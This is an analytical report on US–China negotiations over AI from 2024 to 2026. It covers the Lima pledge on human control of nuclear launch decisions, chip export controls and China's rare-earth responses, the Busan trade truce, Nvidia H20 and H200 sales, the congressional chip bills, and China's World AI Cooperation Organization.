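The presidents next met in Peru, eleven days after Trump won the election. By then the United States had been seeking a Chinese promise on nuclear weapons and AI for some time. The United States, Britain and France had each made such a promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China to do the same. China showed little interest, and in July it suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

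On 10 September about 60 of the 100 governments at a conference in Seoul endorsed a non-binding text on military AI. It included a promise to keep humans in control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. China did not endorse the text, but it might have objected to parts other than the nuclear promise. The text was also not a legal ban, though the headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) makes it sound as if China rejected a treaty.

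The United States then took two measures in the eight weeks before Lima. On 24 October the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI. As part of that policy, it barred American agencies from using AI to bypass the human procedures for ordering a nuclear launch. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* connects this step with the later statement. Four days after the memorandum, the Treasury completed a rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Biden had ordered that rule in August 2023, so its timing probably had more to do with the end of his term than with the summit.

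In Lima both presidents endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, China had never made such a statement before. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) use the same wording. In 2015 the two governments' wording of the promise on cyber theft was nearly the same.

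The sentence doesn't contain the word "AI". Its meaning comes from the surrounding passage, which is about AI in both readouts. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, makes that meaning explicit by adding "instead of AI".

The two governments' accounts of the rest of the passage differed more at first. The White House also said the presidents saw a need to address AI's risks and improve its safety, and wanted both countries to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout omits both points but includes more agreeable ones, such as international cooperation and "AI for good for all".

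About three and a half hours later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry posted a longer account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both missing points. Anyone who compared only the two main readouts would have concluded that China had rejected these points. The ministry may have left them out of its main readout deliberately, since more people read that text, or as part of routine editing.

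### What the sentence covers

Before a nuclear launch, sensors detect a possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, planners prepare a list of targets and responses, and a leader decides. Crews then carry out the order. The Lima sentence clearly applies only to the leader's decision. The American, British and French commitment of 2022 is much wider, because it requires human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions.

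| Possible use of AI | 2022 commitment | Lima sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch | Human control | Human control |
| Early warning of an attack | Human control over critical actions | No rule |
| Choosing targets and drafting responses | Human control over critical actions | No rule |
| Carrying out the order | Human control over critical actions | Unclear |
| Conventional weapons, such as drones | No rule | No rule, only the general call for prudence |

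The most serious omission is probably early warning. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. Petrov could not launch anything, but his judgment determined what his superiors were told. Under the Lima sentence, a government could replace an officer in his role with a computer program. A president would still decide whether to launch, but possibly within a few minutes and based on a false warning that no human had checked.

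The sentence also doesn't specify how much time or information the person in control must have, and the governments didn't arrange any way to check on each other. Inspectors can count missiles, but Sullivan (2026) notes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that it is far harder to establish what an algorithm can do or where a military uses it. The promise is a political commitment, like the one on cyber theft. Private security firms gave outsiders some view of Chinese hacking after 2015, but outsiders have no similar source for this promise.

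### What it cost, and what it was worth

The statement required almost no military concession from either country. The United States had followed a stricter policy since 2022 and had just restated it. According to Zhao, the Chinese specialists who advise on policy already favoured keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the statement did not arise from any fear that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

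Even so, Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. One reason he gives is that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Another is that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so by agreeing to it China would separate itself from a partner. Zhao had also found the subject "politically unappealing" to China's leaders. According to estimates in the RSIS analysis, China's arsenal had grown from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 in early 2024, while the United States had 3,708. A government with a smaller but growing arsenal tends to see talks about nuclear restraint as an attempt to hold it back, so any agreement with Washington about nuclear weapons was a concession for Beijing.

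Sullivan thinks the result was worth the effort because it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing hard. One would expect him to value the sentence highly, since he negotiated it, but the record gives him some support. China had suspended arms-control talks in July and stayed out of the Seoul text in September, yet in November its president endorsed a rule on nuclear weapons in the same words as the American president. A Chinese or American general who proposed an automatic launch system would also now have to explain why the president's published position no longer applied.

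MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the two governments never exchanged anything, because each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge and would have done so whatever the other did. In their view, the negotiators settled only when and where to announce it. They regard this as a good model for future talks because neither side has to trust the other. McGuire thinks it is no model for the harder agreements, which would have to limit what China can build. Nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one", he writes, because neither military would willingly give up the advantages of AI in anything else. He wrote this before the presidents issued their 2026 Shenzhen statement on military decisions.

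MacCarthy and Schonander seem right about the restraint, since nobody has identified a system that either government gave up. Sullivan is right that the agreement was hard to get. If Beijing needed a year to accept a rule that changed none of its plans, it would presumably need far longer to accept one that did. ThePrint reported at the time that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks or action, and none followed under Biden.

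The chip rule does not seem to have helped either. No participant has connected the Lima sentence with export controls, and China got no relief from them in return, whereas the 2015 threat of sanctions probably did win a promise from Beijing. Persistence and a narrower text than the one in Seoul are better explanations. It may also have mattered that Xi could endorse the nuclear rule as Biden's equal instead of signing a document that other governments had drafted.

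### The exchange of controls in December 2024

In Lima, Xi again criticised American technology policy. He said a major country should not pursue "small yard, high fences", a phrase Sullivan had used for strict controls on a small number of technologies. Biden told him that the controls would continue.

On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the Commerce Department extended its export controls to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software for making or designing chips. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and supplies it with data. China could make some AI processors of its own but depended on foreign firms for the best memory. The department also added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to its list of those that need a licence to receive American technology.

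The administration had spent much of the year discussing the equipment controls with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make many of the same machines. Those long negotiations and the approaching end of Biden's term are enough to explain the date, though officials may also have waited until the summit was over.

China's Commerce Ministry responded within a day, on 3 December, by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States and promising stricter checks on graphite. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in specialised chips and infrared equipment, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium. The ministry also threatened legal action against anyone in a third country who passed the banned materials on to American buyers, a method Washington had long used in its own controls.

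A reply this quick suggests that Beijing had prepared it in advance. China had required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023 and for antimony since September 2024, so officials needed only to stop issuing licences for one country.

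## Busan, October 2025: chips and rare earths traded, AI safety left out

In the five weeks before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the United States and China each issued an export rule much broader than the ones they had imposed on each other in December 2024. Biden had refused to bargain over such measures, but Trump's negotiators did, and within two weeks of the meeting each government had suspended its new rule for a year. The deal also covered soybeans, port fees and chemicals used to make illegal drugs, but not AI safety.

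### The rules of September and October

The American rule widened the reach of two Commerce Department lists, the Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology and a list of foreign military users. Both had applied only to the organisations they named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September the department extended the restrictions to any firm that listed companies own by half or more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). The rule adds stakes together, so a chip designer owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another also needs licences, which officials usually refuse. Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025) gives Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips,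 as an example of a company whose affiliates the rule was meant to catch.

The rule took effect immediately, with some exceptions lasting up to 60 days. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said it closed a loophole. No published evidence shows that he had the coming summit in mind.

Beijing answered ten days later, on 9 October, when its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) published several export rules. The widest was *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which also applied to companies outside China. A foreign company would need a Chinese permit to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. The goods included strong magnets, any parts containing them, and the metal targets chipmakers use to deposit thin films. A German firm selling a €1,000 motor to an American customer would need Beijing's permission if the controlled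 metals inside were worth €1.

Under the notice, officials would also decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips, building the machines that produce them, or researching AI with potential military uses. In principle they would refuse permits for foreign militaries, companies on China's own control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. This gave China its own half-ownership rule. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) likened the method to American rules on foreign goods with American content, but noted that the Chinese version covered many commercial goods whether or not they had a security use.

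Beijing's restrictions on exports from China took effect at once, but its rules on foreign-made goods were to start on 1 December. On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports from 1 November, two days after the presidents were due to be in South Korea. Both dates left time for a deal before most of the damage began. The start dates are better evidence of bargaining than the announcement dates, because a government that simply wanted the restriction would have had less reason to wait.

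### What the two governments suspended

Trade officials worked out the terms in Kuala Lumpur in the last week of October. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they discussed export controls, tariffs, rare earths, port fees and farm purchases. The governments never published a joint text, though Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* describes their separate accounts as "generally consistent".

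| Measure | Planned start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US half-ownership rule | 29 September, with some exceptions | Washington suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 |
| Chinese rule on rare-earth goods leaving China | 9 October | Beijing suspended it on 7 November 2025 |
| Chinese rule on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | 1 December | Beijing suspended it before it began |
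| US tariff of an extra 100 per cent | 1 November | Washington never imposed it |

*United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a note from the law firm Wiley, says Washington suspended the half-ownership rule "in return for" China's delay of its October controls. The American rule had been in force for exactly six weeks. ChemRadar's *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 61* (2025) records China's suspension of its controls, and TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) reports that Washington dropped the tariff.

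The rest of the deal concerned older disputes. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, and China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year for the next three years. China would also issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which the White House said would in practice remove every such control imposed since 2023. That would include the December 2024 ban.

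MOFCOM's list of outcomes includes the tariffs and the half-ownership rule but not the general licences. The White House also says China will end its investigations of American chip companies. China's State Council mentions only "the handling of individual cases involving relevant enterprises", and it is unclear whether this is the same promise.

On the new export rules alone, the deal returned both governments to where they had been on 28 September. Beijing arguably did better there. It got rid of a rule, at least for a year, that American officials had wanted for its own sake, and most of the measures it gave up in return had not yet taken effect. It also learned that threatening the supply of magnets could stop an American export control. Washington gained mainly in the older disputes, over farm goods and the metals China had cut off in 2024.

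Neither government repealed its rule, so each can bring it back without drafting a new one. The two governments have since extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the meeting expected in Miami.

### Why AI safety was missing

The White House fact sheet has no clause on AI. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi named AI as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with fighting telephone fraud and infectious diseases. The presidents announced no new AI talks and did not repeat the sentence on nuclear weapons from the Lima meeting.

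No official has explained why AI safety was left out, but the preparations explain much of it. Treasury, trade and commerce officials had drafted the deal, working to deadlines of 1 November for the tariff and 1 December for the rare-earth rules. Failed talks would soon have stopped factories, while delaying a discussion of AI safety did neither government any measurable harm.

Neither government had much reason to raise AI safety. Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and his AI plan of July 2025 was largely about outcompeting China and selling American AI abroad. Chinese diplomats had used the 2024 safety talks in Geneva to complain about chip controls. By October 2025 they no longer needed safety talks for that, because China's rare-earth rules gave them the leverage to contest the controls directly.

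### The H20 and the H200

The Busan lists did not change the limits on AI chips. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had talked about chips, but not about Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced generation. The bargaining over Nvidia's older chips had begun that spring with the H20, which it had designed for China.

The H20 scores about 2,368 on the 2023 scale, well below the licence threshold of 4,800. But it has very fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and orders.

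In July the administration reversed itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the change was part of an agreement to get Chinese magnets, and Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip that Washington had used in trade talks in Geneva and London. Bessent was speaking after the fact, though, and the administration may have had other reasons for imposing the restriction. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

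Chinese companies bought almost no H20 chips. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials then pressed Chinese companies to avoid it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended just before Busan.

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the summit, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. This was a much larger concession, because the H200 scores roughly 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit and almost seven times the H20's score. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, which then enter the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff before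 they go on to China. The chips probably take this detour because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports.

By 11 May 2026, three days before the Beijing summit, the Commerce Department had cleared 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked for, according to a House committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to China's military. Kessler had pressed his staff to work faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

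Beijing again held back the purchases. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. China licensed them case by case and required the companies to keep most of the chips Washington allowed them to buy outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026) reports that in early September Lutnick still said China had not accepted the offer, and concluded that Washington did not need to relax its controls further.

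By then the officials' account of few orders was becoming outdated. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. AsiaOne adds that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing would not allow large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The $2.4 billion cannot include most of the stored chips, because 600,000 chips would then have sold for only $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price.

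On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, though the Commerce Department had issued a rule on overseas data centres the day before. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑:習特會未談及黃仁勳 H200晶片仍可售華* (2026) reports that Bessent said that week that American policy had not changed and Nvidia could still sell the H200. At the start of December 2026, Nvidia was making no sales of these chips to China, although Washington allowed them and Beijing allowed few.

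AsiaOne says the two governments negotiated the H200 licensing arrangement, but neither has published a Chinese concession in exchange, so it is hard to say what Washington received. The same report says the decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Lobbying and the tariff revenue may explain the decision better than diplomacy does.

### Should Washington trade chip controls at all?

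Opponents of the trades focus on what the chips can do. In July 2025 twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick opposing the sale of the H20. They argued that it was a powerful chip for running advanced models, that China's military would benefit from it, and that sales to China would worsen a shortage at home. By that reasoning, no amount of soybeans or magnets would justify selling the chips, because the buyer keeps the computing power after the trade deal expires.

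Members of Congress have also complained about who decides export policy. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, said just before Xi's September 2026 visit that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law, and wanted Huang "nowhere near the negotiating table". Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes both, along with White House spokesman Kush Desai, who replied that Trump had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Desai's claim is arguable for equipment and subsidiaries but difficult to defend for chips, since Biden's rules would have blocked the H200.

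Nvidia answers the military argument by saying that China's armed forces have not bought its chips. Even if that is true, a civilian company can own the chips and do the armed forces' computing for them.

Huang himself argued for the sales on commercial grounds, saying in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). People who hold this view usually argue that Chinese sales pay for American research, and that Chinese engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips will keep needing them. But Beijing has spent more than a year preventing that dependence, even leaving hundreds of thousands of chips in warehouses while its own companies were short of computing power. Defenders of sales can reply that Beijing learned to avoid American suppliers because of years of American controls.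 If so, Washington may have relaxed the controls too late to win the market back.

The argument from leverage is that the United States needs rare earths now and cannot replace them quickly, and that export controls are among the few things Beijing will make concessions to have removed. This argument doesn't depend on Chinese companies buying anything. Busan is the best evidence for it, because Beijing suspended its rare-earth rules and Washington gave up an export control in return. But China had imposed those rules in response to that control. If each new American restriction produces a Chinese one, and the two governments then trade both away, bargaining only recovers what the United States lost by imposing its restriction.

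Beijing denies that the controls protect American security and calls them an attempt to contain China's development. It points to how far they have spread, from the fastest chips in 2022 to slower ones, then to memory and chipmaking machines, and in 2025 to firms that Washington had never named. When senators moved to write more of the controls into law, Beijing warned of harm to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American officials reply that their target is China's military. The H200 decision also fits poorly with a policy of containment, and Beijing somewhat weakened its case against controls that reach into other countries when it issued such controls itself on 9 October 2025.

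The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the half-ownership rule gave Washington much more bargaining power than the limits on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. Beijing plainly wanted the rule removed, but it showed little interest in the two chips once it could have them. The opponents' security argument is strongest for chips that Beijing does want, probably Blackwell and its successors.

### The chip bills in the defence bill

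Congress has been trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes four bills.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track where their advanced chips are |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines for China |
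| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms renting chips in overseas data centres |

The Overwatch Act would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Under the MATCH Act, Washington would penalise allies that do not cooperate by applying its own licence rules to their companies' machines. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which makes many of those machines.

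Supporters chose to put the measures in the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, the senators managing that bill planned to add the first three measures to a package of agreed changes, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. A House committee had already approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. In August, three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, urged House leaders to keep the measures in the bill (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026). The following week, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google asked House leaders to leave out the tracking requirement. It argued that foreign customers would lose trust in American products if they thought the US government controlled those products.

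The defence bill then stalled until after the November elections, and the politics shifted during the delay. Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, an allegation Beijing denies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that he saw "a developing consensus" for limits on chip exports. Bessent disagreed that Congress needed to do more, telling CNBC on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

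Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. By 6 December congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. If the Blackwell ban becomes law, Trump will not be able to offer Xi those chips while it lasts, but he could still offer him the H200.

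## China's proposals for world AI governance, 2023–2026

Apart from its rare-earth controls, China has mostly used diplomacy to respond to US limits on which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. It can't restrict access to AI models in the same way, because many of the best Chinese ones are open-weight. Since 2023 it has proposed AI governance principles, an action plan and an international organisation in Shanghai. The United States has not joined that organisation or proposed a rival.

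### The initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the Biden administration tightened its chip rule. He was speaking at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes eleven recommendations. Many governments could accept most of them, including matching tests to a system's level of risk, protecting personal data, and always keeping AI under human control. Xi spoke of human control again at the White House in September 2026.

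Other proposals serve Chinese interests more directly. China proposes that suppliers of AI respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody use AI to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". Beijing could presumably cite that phrase against a foreign chatbot that criticises the Communist Party.

The fourth recommendation opposes "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, and disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It names no country, but the description fits American chip controls better than any other policy of the time. It also calls for AI technology to be available on open-source terms, which would make any government's power to withhold it less useful.

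The last recommendation is to give developing countries a greater say in AI governance and help them catch up. It also supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. China sent the text to the UN five days after Xi's speech, in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

On military AI, the initiative calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be "prudent and responsible". A year later, the White House used the same two words in its account of the Lima meeting. American diplomats already favoured "responsible", but "prudent" may well have come from the Chinese side.

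### From a proposal to 38 members

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI with development and national sovereignty, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026). The resolution came from a group of eighty countries and UN bodies that China and Zambia lead.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that he warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly". The conference also issued a thirteen-step action plan on subjects such as data centres, data standards and safety. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI "an international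 public good".

Xi promoted WAICO at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, two days after he met Trump in Busan and after Trump had gone home. According to Fudan University, this was the first time Xi had formally presented the organisation at a multilateral summit. The APEC leaders adopted their own AI text that day, APEC (2025), which begins with AI's promise for innovation and productivity. Washington could have blocked that text because APEC works by consensus, but it had no power to block WAICO.

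Before July 2026, no government had publicly announced that it would join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In May, Basu still thought developing countries had not backed it. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. The list below is from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards.

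| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined soon after |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Oman | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
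| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. The first 37 have about 40 per cent of the world's land and people, though a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites puts both shares at nearly half. China alone has more than two-fifths of the members' combined population. India's World notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country has joined or is likely to. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which all have large AI ambitions, are also missing from SESEC's list.

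Xi called the organisation an answer to "the call of the Global South", meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, praised it as a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. But that initiative supported talks about an institution within the UN framework, and WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) points out. China still calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. Basu expects Beijing to use WAICO to settle common positions among friendly governments before they negotiate at the UN.

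### What the charter allows

The founding agreement is a treaty, unlike the promises made at the summits. It limits the organisation to civilian AI, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The functions he lists include matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, providing training, encouraging open-source work, and bringing members' rules and technical standards closer together. None involves inspecting a company's models or limiting what it may build. The complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" has softened into the aim of an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI.

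A Council of all the members will make decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide anything. It must first seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision over the others' objections. Magliveras mentions no Chinese veto, though China will have the advantages of being the host.

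Members will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the Council may also consider their wealth. The Council has not yet set the amounts. It may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, provided the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes, so Chinese technology companies could become major donors if the members allowed it.

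The agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it. Magliveras worries that a body with three members could start work while the other signatories delay. Two members would then be enough for a meeting, and one could decide alone if the other abstained. Any member can leave with a year's notice.

On 6 November 2026 the standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first country to ratify it (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The agreement therefore still needed two more ratifications. Guo described the organisation as still in preparation, and SESEC had earlier found that its leadership was unsettled. The state-run Economic Daily praised China for acting within four months and argued that AI governance could not wait (经济日报,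 *人工智能全球治理重在行动*, 2026).

Some of China's help to developing countries does not depend on WAICO. At the July conference Xi offered them 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years, according to Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*. That averages 1,000 places a year for more than a hundred countries, which is useful for training officials but far too few to build an industry.

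### The American answer

Three days before Li proposed the organisation, the White House published America's AI Action Plan. Its international part aims to get allies and partners to use American technology, keep advanced chips from rivals, and counter Chinese influence in the bodies that discuss AI rules and standards. Basu understates the plan by writing that its diplomacy is limited to countering Chinese influence in those bodies, because selling technology can also spread rules. A country that builds its public services on American chips and models will probably adopt American technical standards with them.

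An executive order issued the same day required the Commerce Department to set up an export programme. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security tools and applications, and the government supports the packages it selects with financing and diplomacy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, summed up the aim at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026: "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack."

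The administration also rejects centralised international control of AI, as Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025, five weeks before Busan. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly, over strong US objections, to approve a panel of 40 scientists to study AI's effects and risks, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel only assesses evidence, so Washington evidently objects even to bodies with much less power than a regulator. The administration had also cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and left several international groups, which Basu thinks gave Beijing an opening.

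One American argument against the Chinese proposals is commercial. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) warn in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that as Beijing's approach to regulation spreads, Chinese companies will find it easier to export models, while American companies will face higher costs and awkward political choices. Basu worries more about censorship, because a Chinese model might suppress discussion of the right to protest wherever a customer runs it.

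The two offers compete for many of the same customers. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, describes China's offer as a combination of open models, low prices, infrastructure and cooperation. American technology is often better, but a buyer of American chips depends on Washington's goodwill. The 2023 chip rule also covered dozens of other countries, so Li's warning about monopoly probably appealed to governments that had no dispute with the United States.

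### Sincere policy, or a higher price for restrictions?

The proposals may be sincere, in that Beijing would have made them even without American chip controls. They may also be meant to make those controls harder for Washington to maintain. If enough governments agree that the controls are illegitimate, Washington will have more trouble recruiting allies to enforce them, even if Beijing never trades the proposals for anything.

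The dates give little support to a link with the summits.

| Date | Step | Distance from a US–China summit | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Xi announces the initiative | 28 days before Woodside | Belt and Road Forum |
| 26 July 2025 | Li proposes WAICO | 96 days before Busan | World AI Conference |
| 1 November 2025 | Xi promotes WAICO | 2 days after Busan | APEC leaders' meeting |
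| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign | 70 days before Washington | Eve of the World AI Conference |
| 6 November 2026 | China ratifies | 13 days before Shenzhen | Session of the legislature's standing committee |

Only the first and last steps count as pre-summit moves, and scheduling is a simpler explanation for both. The 2023 forum ran on 17 and 18 October, and the American rule came out on the first day. Xi would have spoken on the 18th whatever Washington did, and his officials could hardly have drafted eleven recommendations overnight. They could have added the sentence on coercive measures late, since Washington had warned Beijing that the rule was coming. But they already had reason enough to complain about the original chip rule, which had been in force since October 2022.

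Some evidence also suggests that the initiative had domestic roots. The Chinese central government's *Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* had already called for international AI standards and norms in February 2023. Two weeks after Xi's speech, an official of China's internet regulator proposed that the country's cybersecurity standards committee use the initiative as a guiding framework, SESEC reports. There would have been little need for this if the government had wanted only a diplomatic talking point. The initiative's calls for risk tests and traceable systems resemble rules China was writing at home. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment traces those rules to face-swap apps, investigative journalism and the ideas of Chinese companies, rather than to rivalry over chips. However, the February 2023 paper came four months after the first big chip rule, so it is not evidence of what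 Beijing would have proposed without that rule.

Chinese writers mostly present the proposals as a public service. Liang (2025), in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, says the action plan reflects "broad international consensus", and Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, credits it to China and "global partners". Both wrote for state media, which were unlikely to publish criticism of the plan. Yao Xu and colleagues give a more useful account in Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). They want the two governments to handle crises, military AI and misuse between themselves, and leave the sharing of AI's benefits to bodies with wider membership. WAICO's limit to civilian AI fits that division, and on this view it exists to do work that US–China talks cannot.

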